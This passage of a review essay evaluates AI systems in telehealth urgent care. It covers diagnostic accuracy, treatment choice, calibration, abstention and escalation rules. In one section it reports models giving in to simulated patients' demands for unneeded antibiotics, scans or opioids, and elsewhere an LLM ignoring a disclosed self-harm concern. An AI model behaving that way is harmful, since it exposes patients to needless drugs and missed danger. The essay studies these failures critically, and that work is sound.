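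Each case began with a complaint of one or two sentences, and an LLM played the patient. Eight physicians, three of them still in training, each took 30 cases, and Doctorina took all 150. The researchers later added four general-purpose models, whose only instruction was "Pretend you're a doctor and consult a patient." The table shows how often each one's main diagnosis matched the intended diagnosis, and how often it matched either that or an alternative the case writers had listed as reasonable.

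| | Intended diagnosis | Intended diagnosis or listed alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 97.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.7% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7% | 78.7% |
| Physicians | 57.0% | 85.0% |

Doctorina gave the intended diagnosis more often than the physicians did, by 25 percentage points (95% confidence interval 17.7 to 32.7). Its lead over Kimi K3, a Chinese general-purpose model, was 3.3 points and could be due to chance. Most of the physicians' supposed mistakes were diagnoses that the case writers had considered reasonable. By the measure in the second column, which accepts these diagnoses, the physicians did better than GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini. Doctorina still did best, with a main diagnosis outside the accepted list in about 3% of cases, compared with 15% for the physicians.

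The conditions were hard on the physicians. They typed their questions, couldn't look anything up, and had about six hours in a single session for 30 consultations, or roughly 12 minutes each. When asked several unrelated questions at once, the simulated patient answered only the first one or two. In Shah and colleagues' simulated video visits, where physicians could see and hear the patient, the physicians' differential diagnoses scored 84% and those of Google's AI co-clinician scored 73%. With 30 visits on each side, that gap could also be due to chance, but it is in the opposite direction.

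The scoring may have helped Doctorina too. The doctors who marked the answers could see whether they came from Doctorina or a physician. The researchers had planned two main measures, top-1 and top-3 accuracy, but dropped top-3 afterwards because the marking sheets had not recorded it properly. They also had four runs of Doctorina to choose from. They excluded two because the company's development lead identified them as coming from a different version of the software, and used the more complete of the other two for the main result. The choice between those two made little difference, since the other run beat the physicians by 23.7 points.

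Both runs produced a diagnosis in 143 cases, and in 17 of these one was right and the other wrong. The same patient with the same complaint could therefore get a different answer on another day, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. Doctors are inconsistent too, but the study didn't have any physician repeat a case.

All five AI systems failed to name the intended diagnosis in eight cases. In seven of those, every physician who took the case missed it too. These cases may just be difficult, or the facts available to the simulated patient may have pointed to a different diagnosis, which would mean the reference diagnosis was wrong.

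The result supports the conclusion that several current AI systems are better than unaided doctors at identifying a patient's condition from a typed conversation. I would not take the 25 points as the gap between Doctorina and a Polish family doctor in ordinary practice.

### Why agreement with a doctor isn't accuracy

Doctronic, another company, tested its system on real urgent care patients but used the treating clinician's judgement as the reference. In *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues (2025), who all own shares in the company, analysed 500 consecutive telehealth visits from the first week of March 2025. The system first chatted with each patient and wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses. A clinician received the note before seeing the patient over video.

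An LLM compared the two sets of notes. Doctronic's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, and one of its top four matched in 95.4%. The LLM judged the treatment plans compatible in 99.2%.

One patient was a 41-year-old woman with a sore throat who had been ill for two days, with chills, a headache and an upset stomach. Doctronic ranked a viral infection first and strep third, and suggested a rapid strep test, with amoxicillin only if the test was positive. The clinician learned that the woman's daughter had just been diagnosed with strep, gave the woman a Centor score of 3 and decided to treat her for strep. The study counted this as a disagreement on the first diagnosis but a match on treatment. A physician who reviewed both notes preferred neither. Neither note includes a strep test result, so the study can't show which diagnosis was right.

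Even if the clinicians had never seen Doctronic's notes, 81% agreement would be a poor measure of its accuracy. In an invented example, 1,000 patients each have one correct diagnosis, the clinician gets 900 right, and the system agrees with the clinician on 810. The table shows the two extremes that fit these numbers.

| | System at its best | System at its worst |
|---|---|---|
| They agree and are right | 810 | 710 |
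| They agree and are wrong | 0 | 100 |
| They disagree and the clinician is right | 90 | 190 |
| They disagree and the system is right | 100 | 0 |
| **Total the system gets right** | **910** | **710** |

With 81% agreement, the system could be slightly better than the clinician or far worse. A system that copied the clinician's every mistake would have 100% agreement and be right only 900 times. If the treating clinician's opinion is the reference, the clinician scores 100% by definition, and every mistake the system corrects counts against the system. Agreement can therefore never show that a system is better than a clinician, and it can show that the system is as good only if researchers know how often the two are wrong together.

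In Doctronic's study, the clinicians saw the notes first, which probably raised the agreement. Hayat and colleagues acknowledge this and write that their findings "show agreement, not accuracy". They still conclude that Doctronic can assess patients safely on its own, but agreement can't establish that.

One physician reviewed 97 pairs of notes with differing diagnoses (two more than the 81% agreement rate implies) to judge which was right. The physician judged Doctronic's better in 35 and the clinician's better in 9, found that 36 gave the same diagnosis in different words, and couldn't decide in 17. The physician could tell which notes were the AI's, which could have biased these judgments. Nobody checked the roughly 400 visits in which Doctronic and the clinician agreed, so any mistakes they shared would have been missed. Because disagreements already counted against Doctronic, reviewing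 only those could improve its result but never worsen it.

A fairer method is to have independent experts judge both answers in every case, including those where they agree. The Cedars-Sinai study came closer to this. An intake program and the physicians agreed in only 56.8% of visits, but according to Hayat and colleagues, expert reviewers rated the program's recommendations as optimal in 77.1% of cases and the physicians' in 67.1%. By agreement alone, the program would have looked much worse than Doctronic. The reviewers' ratings are still opinions, and they can't reveal an abscess that nobody looked for. Finding those mistakes requires following patients after the visit, including those who seemed to have been treated correctly.

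## Choosing treatment and writing a new prescription

A correct diagnosis doesn't settle which medication the patient should take, and models are worse at that choice than at diagnosis. In TeleMedBench's simulated consultations, every model scored lowest on medications. An otherwise good prescription can be dangerous if it fails any one of several separate checks.

### The checks behind a prescription

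The table applies the checks to the woman with the sore throat and positive strep test. A "fixed rule" is an if-then instruction that software can follow without AI.

| Check | In her case | How far a fixed rule can go |
|---|---|---|
| Does she need a drug? | Yes, the swab is positive | Most of the way, with a score and a test, if she fits the patients the score was designed for |
| Which drug? | Penicillin or amoxicillin | All the way, once the diagnosis is right |
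| Dose and duration | 500 mg of penicillin V twice a day for ten days | All the way |
| Allergies | What happened when she last took penicillin | It can block a recorded allergy, but someone has to ask about unrecorded ones |
| Interactions | Whether ibuprofen for the pain clashes with her other drugs | It can flag the pair, but choosing which drug to give up takes judgment |
| Pregnancy | Penicillin is suitable, though some other antibiotics aren't | All the way, once someone asks |
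| Kidney function | Rarely matters at 30, often does at 80 | All the way, given a recent blood test |
| Resistance | No known resistance to penicillin in strep | Part of the way, using local laboratory figures |

The rules depend on complete and accurate patient information. Software that checks a new drug against the allergy list will approve amoxicillin for a patient with a penicillin allergy if her list is empty because nobody asked her about allergies.

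### The sore throat, check by check

The Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA) updated its advice on whom to test for strep in October 2025, its first major revision since 2012 (Contemporary Pediatrics, *IDSA recommends use of scoring systems to guide testing*). Testing still starts at a score of 2 (McGrath, *Optimizing Care in Streptococcal Pharyngitis*), so the woman, who scores 3, gets a swab.

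A program could apply that rule in one line, but it would also need to know when the rule doesn't fit:

- The scores apply only in the first three days of illness. She is on day two. On day five the system would have to notice that her score means little.
- One version of the Centor score, called McIsaac, takes off a point for patients over 45.
- Neither version counts contact with someone who has strep. In Doctronic's study, the clinician treated a woman with a sore throat after learning that her daughter had just been diagnosed.
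- About 5% of adults carry strep without being ill from it, so a positive swab can come from a carrier who has a cold. This is another reason not to swab people with low scores.

The score also depends on an examination. In *Feasibility of utilizing the Modified Centor Criteria in adult virtual care* (Allabban, Shah and colleagues, 2025), clinicians scored 40 adults with sore throats in person, and two others scored the same patients remotely. The two remote clinicians always agreed on whether a patient needed a test, but they agreed less often with the in-person clinician (a kappa of 0.68). This suggests that a remote examination loses some information, although the sample was small.

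Even with a perfect examination, her treatment would depend on where she lives. Under the rule from NICE, the body that writes England's clinical guidelines, a score of 3 or more means antibiotics, either at once or as a prescription to use if she doesn't improve. *Adherence to NICE Guidelines and Centor Criteria in Acute Sore Throat Management*, an audit of an English emergency department, applied this rule using the McIsaac version of the score. The 30-year-old would therefore be offered antibiotics without a swab, while a 50-year-old with the same symptoms would score 2 and get advice on painkillers and rest. In the United States, both would get a swab.

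If she needs an antibiotic, the choice depends on whether she is allergic to penicillin and how severely. AHRQ reserves certain drugs, which some strep strains resist, for patients with severe penicillin allergy. A wrong answer about her allergy therefore either risks a dangerous reaction or gives her a less reliable drug unnecessarily. A program can follow AHRQ's rule, but many people who say they are allergic remember only that their mother told them so, and the clinician has to decide how seriously to take that.

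Other choices depend on the patient's circumstances and the drug supply. McGrath notes that a single injection of penicillin suits patients who are vomiting or unlikely to finish ten days of tablets, but that recalls and backorders have made it scarce. An AI system would need to know what the local pharmacy has in stock.

### AI and physicians at Cedars-Sinai

The fullest study of AI treatment advice in urgent care took place at Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual clinic that the Los Angeles hospital group runs with the technology company K Health. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (April 2025), compared the AI's advice with what the physician eventually did.

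K Health's system combines several specialised machine-learning models, trained on records from a large US telehealth clinic, with rules based on guidelines. It asks the patient about 25 questions over five minutes, reads the medical record, ranks possible diagnoses and suggests prescriptions, tests and referrals. The physician then sees the patient by video. The system is not an LLM, so its results are weak evidence of how a chatbot would prescribe.

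The clinic had 1,023 visits from adults with acute symptoms between 12 June and 14 July 2024. The researchers reduced these to 461:

1. They kept the 733 visits for respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye and dental symptoms, on which earlier work had found the AI accurate.
2. They dropped 94 with incomplete records, such as a missing video.
3. They dropped 133 in which the AI had withheld its advice because it was unsure how urgent the case was.
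4. They dropped 45 handled by clinicians who weren't physicians.

The first and third steps favour the AI because the study covers only the complaints it handled well and the cases in which it was confident enough to give advice.

The AI and the physician counted as agreeing only if they matched on the group of diagnoses, the drug and its dose, the type of laboratory test, and both urgent and non-urgent referrals. They agreed in 262 visits (56.8%) and disagreed in 199.

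Four physicians with at least ten years' experience then graded both sides' decisions in all 199 disagreements and in a random 85 of the 262 agreements, which the researchers weighted to represent the full set. Two reviewers read each patient's answers and the transcript of the video visit, spending about 20 minutes per case. A third joined them if their grades differed by more than one level, which happened in 114 of the 199 disagreements. The table gives an example of each grade and the share of visits that received it, with 95% confidence intervals for the highest and lowest grades.

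| Grade | Example | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Amoxicillin for a sore throat with a Centor score of 4 | 77.1% (72.7–80.9) | 67.1% (62.9–71.1) |
| Reasonable | A throat culture at a Centor score of 1 | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | Antibiotics for a viral cold | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | A drug the patient is known to be allergic to | 2.8% (1.4–5.2) | 4.6% (2.9–7.3) |

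The AI's lead on optimal decisions is unlikely to be chance. But the intervals for potentially harmful decisions overlap, so the study doesn't establish that the AI was safer. The AI's decisions were potentially harmful in about 13 visits and the physicians' in about 21, including about 8 visits where both were. In about 12 other visits, the AI's advice was optimal and the physician's was potentially harmful, while the reverse happened in about 3.

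Urinary complaints made up a fifth of the visits but accounted for roughly two thirds of the AI's net lead. Reviewers preferred the AI in 40.8% of those visits and the physician in 9.2%. For respiratory symptoms, the largest group, they preferred the AI in 15.9% and the physician in 11.7%, and for vaginal symptoms they preferred each equally often. Joshua Pevnick, one of the study's senior researchers, said in Cedars-Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025) that the AI was especially good at flagging urinary infections that might be resistant and suggesting a culture before treatment. That skill is valuable, but it is one check out of eight, and a fairly simple rule about recurrent infections might provide much of the same benefit.

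### Why reviewers preferred one side

Reviewers gave their reasons for 111 disagreements in which the AI and the physician got different grades and at least one grade was inadequate or potentially harmful. They preferred the AI in 71 of these (64%) and the physician in 40. UCSF CODEX's digest reports the 64% as a share of all disagreements, but it applies only to these 111. The table lists the main reasons.

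| Reason | Preferred | Share of the 111 |
|---|---|---|
| Physician skipped a needed test or treated without good grounds | AI | 22.8% |
| Physician departed from guidelines | AI | 16.3% |
| Physician didn't send the patient for in-person care | AI | 15.2% |
| Physician missed a risk factor or red flag | AI | 4.4% |
| AI sent the patient to an emergency department without need | Physician | 8.0% |
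| Patient's account changed between the chat and the visit | Physician | 6.2% |
| AI didn't send the patient for in-person care | Physician | 5.9% |
| AI's diagnosis was wrong, often because it couldn't see the patient | Physician | 4.4% |
| AI skipped a needed test or treated without good grounds | Physician | 3.3% |
| AI missed a risk factor or red flag | Physician | 3.1% |

The physicians mostly made familiar errors, such as prescribing antibiotics or steroid tablets for viral infections and third-line antibiotics for simple urinary infections. The AI's errors came from information it couldn't observe or hadn't been given. It recommended the emergency department for young, healthy people with COVID-19, and it overlooked a history of heart failure in a patient who coughed at night and was breathless lying down.

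Zeltzer and colleagues conclude that the AI was better at identifying critical red flags. The red-flag figures are weak evidence for this, because 4.4% and 3.1% of 111 cases are about five and three patients. The gap in referrals for in-person care is larger and is stronger evidence.

### How far to trust the comparison

K Health paid for the study, and its employees extracted the data and helped conduct the reviews. Researchers at Tel Aviv University and Cedars-Sinai designed the study and led its interpretation, but Cedars-Sinai is K Health's partner in the clinic. The reviewers also knew which recommendations came from the AI, because the AI's and the physicians' were in different formats, so their opinions of the system could have affected their grades.

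The physicians had to scroll down to see the AI's advice, so nobody knows whether they read it. Zeltzer and colleagues think this makes their estimate conservative, because reading good advice would have improved the physicians' decisions and narrowed the gap with the AI. But the physicians could also have copied some of the AI's mistakes, which might explain part of the 8 visits in which both the AI's advice and the physician's decision were potentially harmful. Separating the two effects would require a group of physicians who had no access to the advice.

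The study also didn't follow the patients afterwards, so a "potentially harmful" grade is only a reviewer's prediction. The study doesn't show whether those patients came to harm or whether patients with "optimal" plans recovered sooner.

### What LLMs get wrong when they prescribe

LLMs are usually good at deciding whether a patient needs an antibiotic and worse at the details of the prescription. Nguyen, Amin and colleagues (2025), in *GP or ChatGPT?*, gave 24 vignettes of common infections to six LLMs and to four general practitioners (GPs), one each from Ireland, the UK, the United States and Norway. Half of the cases called for an antibiotic. The table shows the range of percentage scores, with each GP marked against their own country's guidelines.

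| | Four GPs | LLMs, US guidelines | LLMs, UK | LLMs, Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to prescribe | 83–92 | 88–100 | 88–100 | 92–96 |
| Which antibiotic | 58–92 | 50–100 | 50–100 | 50–67 |
| Dose and duration | 50–75 | 0–75 | 8–92 | 0–17 |
| Cited the right guideline | 100 | 29–100 | 4–96 | 0–13 |

The models matched or beat the GPs on the question that requires the most clinical thought, and did worst on dose and duration, which anyone can look up. The Norwegian results suggest that the models were reproducing their training data, which was mostly American. The models also differed widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 92% of doses and durations right under the UK guidelines, better than any of the GPs did under their own guidelines.

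All six models date from 2024, and a system that searches the local guideline before answering should avoid many of these errors. The study also included only one GP per country. But the pattern recurs in a comparison of 14 models cited in the review *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*. Those models chose the right antibiotic in 30% to 100% of cases and the right dose and duration in 0% to 92%, and several invented references.

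The same review includes evidence from sicker patients in hospital. In a test of GPT-4 on 44 real patients, 64% of its initial treatments were appropriate and 16% of its recommendations were potentially harmful, for example because the drug would not work on the bacteria. In another study, 13% of LLM recommendations were harmful or inadequate, compared with 4% of experts' recommendations. Urgent care patients seldom have infections this serious, so the rate of harmful recommendations would probably be lower for them.

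Clinicians also make many prescribing errors. *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025) cites data from a children's hospital where pharmacists found at least one error in 81% of discharge prescriptions. A fair test of an AI prescriber would have pharmacists check its prescriptions in the same way.

### Drug safety in real records

Looking up doses would not fix most of the harder errors. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested an open-weight OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, on the coded records of 277 adults in north-west England. The model had to find problems with their medicines and propose what to do, and an experienced clinician marked its answers.

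The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem and wrongly flagged 12 of the 71 who didn't, but it identified both the problems and the remedy correctly in only 130 of the 277 (46.9%). The researchers sorted the 178 failures into five types.

| Type of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acted when it should have found out more | 51 | Withheld methotrexate because of an interaction, without asking the specialist, though stopping it could cause a relapse |
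| Applied a guideline without adjusting for the patient | 49 | Restarted four heart drugs in a frail 80-year-old who had stopped them nine months earlier |
| Misunderstood how UK care works | 30 | Took two strengths of a blood pressure drug for a duplicate, when the patient needed both to make up the dose |
| Got a fact wrong | 25 | Thought a brand of angina tablet contained an opioid |
| Chose the right goal but an unsafe way to reach it | 23 | Stopped a contraceptive pill before arranging another method |

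Only 25 of the 178 failures (14%) were factual errors, the kind a drug database could correct. In the methotrexate case, the model caught the drug's interaction with a common type of painkiller, which a fixed rule can also catch, but failed at the part that takes judgment.

A clinician judged that 92% of the failures would have caused no harm or only mild harm if someone had followed the advice. One failure, advice to stop verapamil at once in a patient who needed it to control their heart rate, could have caused severe harm. Normand and colleagues point out that adjusting long-term drugs may be less dangerous than treating acute illness.

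This result probably understates what current systems can do. The model was small by the standards of late 2026 and had no drug reference to consult, and the records had no written notes that might have explained why a patient stopped a drug. However, the clinician saw the model's answer before judging each case, which tends to raise agreement. The most useful finding for urgent care is that average scores fell as patients became more complicated, from 0.83 (out of 1) for people on up to four drugs to 0.65 for those on fifteen or more. A system tested on healthy 30-year-olds could therefore do much worse with older patients who take many drugs.

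### When the patient insists

Some patients keep asking for a drug they don't need. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with an LLM playing a patient who never accepts a refusal. In one scenario, the patient was a 35-year-old who had had facial pain and a blocked nose for eight days, without fever. Guidelines reserve antibiotics for sinusitis that lasts at least ten days, is severe, or gets worse after improving. The 19 models playing the doctor had the relevant guideline in their instructions, and each conversation ran for ten exchanges.

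Across all the models, the patient got the antibiotics in 37.9% of conversations. Patients with a headache got an unnecessary CT scan in 44.0% of conversations, and patients with back pain got opioids in 27.2%. The rates differed little whether patients said they were afraid, cited a study or kept repeating the demand.

The choice of model mattered far more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3-mini never gave in during 75 conversations each, while Mistral Medium 3.1 always did. GPT-5 refused every request for antibiotics and opioids but ordered the scan in 52% of headache conversations, so a model's response to one kind of request doesn't reliably predict its response to another. Newer or larger models weren't consistently firmer.

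The researchers ran the test in October 2025, when some of the models were already old, and it included no human doctors. Urgent care clinicians also prescribe unnecessary antibiotics, but few of their patients argue for ten rounds, so the simulation measures how models behave under unusual pressure.

Fixed rules would be a simple defence here. A program could refuse antibiotics for mild sinusitis before day ten however often the patient asked, and the LLM could still explain the decision. But a patient who learns the threshold can start a new chat and say it has been ten days, and a system that relies only on typed answers can't check.

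### Whether following guidelines is better treatment

Much of the evidence for AI prescribing is that it follows guidelines more closely than doctors do, but LLMs may not do that reliably. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) tested whether LLMs could recognise guideline recommendations and apply them in a conversation. The best model, GPT-5, applied them correctly in 63% of cases, while even the weakest model recognised them in 71%.

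K Health's system followed guidelines better than the physicians did, but the reviewers' scale defined optimal care as an appropriate diagnosis with management that adhered to guidelines. That definition favors a system with guideline rules built into it. The reviewers could allow for circumstances, such as a patient with a borderline sinus infection who was about to travel, which reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

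The guidelines are also uncertain in places. The reviewers counted amoxicillin at a Centor score of 4 as optimal, in line with AHRQ's guide, but CDC recommends testing first. According to McGrath, 51% to 69% of patients in the highest-scoring group have strep, so treating all of them without a swab would give 31 to 49 of every 100 an antibiotic they don't need. A reviewer who followed CDC would mark down every prescription written without a test. The guidelines call for a ten-day course to prevent rheumatic fever, but that complication is so rare that researchers have struggled to establish whether a shorter course works as well. A system that prescribed five days of penicillin would lose marks for departing from the guideline, though it is uncertain whether its patients would do worse.

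There is still a good argument for judging urgent care prescribing by guidelines. Most patients with sore throats and sinus infections recover whatever the clinician does, so a study of their recovery could miss a real difference in quality. Much of the harm from needless antibiotics also falls on other people, through resistance. Individual patients' outcomes don't capture that harm, and neither does a measure such as NOHARM, for which Wu and colleagues asked experts to rate only medical harm to the patient. For a healthy adult with a cold, following the guideline and treating well are nearly the same thing. They differ for the frail 80-year-old in the English records, whose four heart drugs each followed the guidelines.

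The urinary infections at Cedars-Sinai would be good cases for measuring the difference. Reviewers marked physicians down for treating recurrent infections without a culture, and medical records would show how many of those patients later needed a second antibiotic or hospital admission.

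## Recognising the cases the system should not handle

K Health's results at Cedars-Sinai include only the visits in which its system gave full advice. Any AI system that treated patients on its own would also have to refer some to a clinician, and its safety would depend on referring the right ones. The usual method is selective prediction, in which the system handles a case only when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise escalates it to a clinician. Coverage is the share of cases the system handles, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases.

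### What withholding gains and what it costs

Suppose a system would make 80 errors in 1,000 visits, a rate of 8%. It refers the 200 visits in which it has the least confidence to clinicians, and these contain half of the errors. That leaves 40 errors in 800 visits, so coverage is 80% and selective risk is 5%. Clinicians see 200 more patients, 160 of whom the system would have treated correctly.

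The gain disappears if low confidence doesn't coincide with error. The table shows the same 200 withheld visits, chosen with varying success.

| How the 200 visits were chosen | Errors withheld | Errors left in 800 visits | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence is low where errors are likely | 40 | 40 | 5% |
| No better than at random | 16 | 64 | 8% |
| Worse than at random | 8 | 72 | 9% |

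In the middle row, the clinic pays for 200 clinician visits, and the patients the system handles itself are no safer. The last row is possible if the system is most confident about common illnesses and its errors are cases of rare diseases that resemble them.

Even in the top row, the withheld patients are better off only if clinicians do better than the system would have. If clinicians get 30 of those 200 difficult visits wrong, the service makes 70 errors in total instead of 80. Selective risk also counts every error equally, so the system's 40 remaining errors could include every missed abscess.

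### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so answers it gives with 90% confidence should be right 90% of the time. Researchers usually measure the mismatch as the expected calibration error. They group the answers by stated confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six LLMs on 2,000 medical exam questions and had each rate its certainty in its answers from 0 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the smallest average gap between confidence and accuracy, 6.0 percentage points, though it ranked third for accuracy. Gemini 2.5 ranked second for accuracy but was overconfident, with a gap of 9.4 points. The gap varied more between specialties than between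 the better models. Averaged across all six models, it was 4.1 points in the best specialty and 14.1 in the worst, so a confidence threshold that works for rashes could be unsafe for another complaint.

Selective prediction also requires a system to give its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones, which good calibration doesn't guarantee. A system that reported 92% confidence in every one of the 1,000 visits would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would give no basis for choosing which 200 to withhold. A common measure of this ranking ability is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

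To set the threshold, a clinic would run the system on past cases with known answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a cautious method that uses the upper end of the confidence interval for the error rate instead of the observed rate. With 40 errors in 800 cases, the observed rate is 5%, but the true rate could be as high as about 6.7%. To guarantee an error rate of at most 5%, the clinic would therefore have to make the system withhold answers in more cases. The guarantee also holds only while new patients resemble the past ones, and a bad flu season could change the mix of patients.

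### K Health's withholding rule

K Health's system estimates the probability that a patient needs an emergency department. If the estimate falls in an intermediate range, the system suggests that the physician consider an emergency referral and withholds its other advice, including diagnoses, prescriptions and tests. Outside that range it gives its full advice. Zeltzer and colleagues explain that the aim is for physicians to rely on their own judgment when the urgency is unclear.

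The rule removed 133 of the 639 visits with complete records, so coverage was 79%. Nobody graded the advice the system would have given for the 133 removed visits, so the study can't show whether the rule picked out the system's errors. If half of that advice had been optimal, the AI's share of optimal decisions across all the visits would have been about 71% instead of 77%. The physicians' share would probably have fallen too, since unclear cases are also hard for them.

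An autonomous service built on this system would have to refer more than a fifth of its patients to clinicians. The study's five symptom groups made up 733 of the clinic's 1,023 acute visits, so a service that accepted only those symptoms and withheld advice at the same rate would handle about 57 of every 100 acute visits. For comparison, an AI escalated 28% of requests in Utah's prescription renewal pilot, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*.

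K Health's rule also responds only to doubt about whether a patient needs a hospital. The system could be sure that she doesn't but unsure whether she has strep or a virus, and the rule would still let its prescription through. The rule also passed the visit in which the system overlooked the patient's history of heart failure.

### Whether LLMs know when they are wrong

LLMs are often confident when they are wrong, as both the psychiatric triage test and the AMIE study found.

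Models often don't react to missing facts. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, deleted essential details from medical exam questions and measured how uncertain the models became. Deleting the details affected their uncertainty much less than adding an answer option that let the model abstain. Larger models and instructions to reason step by step brought little improvement. There were exceptions, including GPT-4.1, and the test was multiple-choice, but developers can easily apply the finding by offering "escalate to a clinician" as an explicit choice at every decision.

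Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested the same weakness in triage conversations. They revealed simulated exchanges between a nurse and a patient in stages, and at each stage a model could commit to an urgency level or wait for more of the conversation. Most models committed a quarter or half of the way through, while three emergency clinicians tended to wait longer. On the same 50 conversations, the clinicians' agreement with the correct levels was 0.89 to 0.94, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more. GPT-5.5 reached 0.28 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.22.

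When asked, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 could list the red flags that came up later in the conversation. But removing the later exchanges barely changed the models' answers, whereas removing the opening complaint did, so the first few lines largely determined the triage level. Turning on the models' reasoning modes didn't solve this. The clinicians' agreement was far higher than one would expect in real triage, so the scripted conversations were probably clearer than real ones, which makes the models' scores look worse.

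A better confidence score would therefore reflect what is still unknown. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 existing ways of measuring confidence on 583 cases, giving the models between 1% and 100% of the information about each patient. None was reliable across all three datasets. The paper's own method looks up the typical features of the suspected disease and sorts them into those the patient has reported, those still missing and those the patient's account contradicts. For the woman with the sore throat, strep would score low until someone had asked about her cough and taken a swab, however often the model repeated the diagnosis. The method did better than the existing ones on both LLMs tested, but both were far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

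### Asking again, or asking another model

The simplest check is repeated sampling, in which the system answers the same question several times and escalates the case if the answers differ. This helps, but it misses every error the model makes consistently. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, had a small model answer each exam question eight times. All eight answers agreed on 746 of the MedQA questions (59%), and the agreed answer was wrong on 100 of those (13.4%). On a much harder question set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

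Wang and colleagues then had the system search for evidence against each unanimous answer and answer again. The model abandoned between 14% and 27% of its wrong answers and only 3% to 6% of its right ones, so the challenge helped to identify errors but missed most of them. Combined with a check on whether the eight explanations supported one another, it let the system answer 55% of the unanimous questions with an error rate of 9.0%. The researchers could guarantee only a rate below 15%, which the system would have met by answering all of the questions, with 13.4% errors. To guarantee 10%, the system could answer only 22% of them, even with extra data for setting the threshold. These models had about 8 billion parameters, and larger ones should do better, but *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* found that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were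 also overconfident when researchers measured confidence by repeated sampling.

A second model can check the first, provided that it makes different mistakes. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes this point about clinicians and LLMs, but it applies equally to two LLMs. Suppose a triage system misses 5 of 100 emergencies, and a checker catches 80% of emergencies on its own. If their mistakes are unrelated, the checker will catch 4 of the 5 on average. If both models miss the same unusual presentations, it may catch none. Srirag and colleagues found that their six models agreed with one another more than with the correct answer, and that a majority vote among them didn't help. On written consultations, however, Wu and colleagues found that teams of AI agents gave safer advice than general-purpose LLMs working alone.

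Combining different kinds of checker looks more promising than adding more models. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions* (2026) planted faults in the recorded actions of clinical AI agents. A program with fixed rules caught 71% of the faults, a majority vote of LLM judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. The rules also found 9 problems among 587 unaltered runs that the benchmark's grader had passed. In each, the agent was right to order nothing, but it had not looked up the laboratory result that justified the decision. Because the researchers chose which faults to plant, the checkers would probably catch a smaller share of unexpected errors.

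### Fixed stop rules

For red flags, a developer can use a stop rule, which is a fixed instruction to escalate whenever a particular finding is present, regardless of the model's conclusion or confidence. The system in *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026), which answers questions from patients who have left hospital, sends chest pain, severe bleeding, anaphylaxis and suicidal thoughts straight to a human, without the LLM composing a reply. For a sore throat, a stop rule could cover red flags such as drooling.

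Stop rules lower coverage, because a rule for chest pain also escalates people with a pulled muscle. They work only if the system has the relevant information. A rule for sudden severe headache would not have helped the participant in the Oxford study who never mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. The system therefore has to ask every patient about each red flag as a fixed part of the interview.

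An LLM usually then turns the patient's reply into a yes or a no. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) describes a safeguard for mental-health chatbots that makes each decision by applying clinicians' rules to sixteen facts about the conversation. A reviewer can trace a mistake to a particular rule or fact. But the study had no clinicians' labels for the individual facts, so it couldn't establish how often the safeguard extracted them correctly.

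Vague answers make these cases hard to recognise. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) compared an LLM with clinicians interviewing patients from written cases. In six of the LLM's ten runs, the patient disclosed a safety concern and the LLM changed the subject without acknowledging it. When asked about self-harm, one patient answered "not really" and spoke of being tired of everything, and the LLM moved on to concentration problems. A clinician who got a similar answer kept asking for six turns. A rule that checked only whether the system had asked about self-harm would have passed the LLM's interview, so a safe rule has to treat anything other than a clear "no" as a reason to ask again or escalate.

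### Patients outside the intended scope

Developers can also decide in advance which patients a system should never handle. The AMIE study excluded pregnancy and mental health problems, as well as patients with more than one complaint. Supervising physicians could stop a conversation for four reasons: a risk of harm to the patient or others, serious distress caused by the chat, potential for clinical harm, or a request from the patient. An autonomous system would have to recognise the first three by itself.

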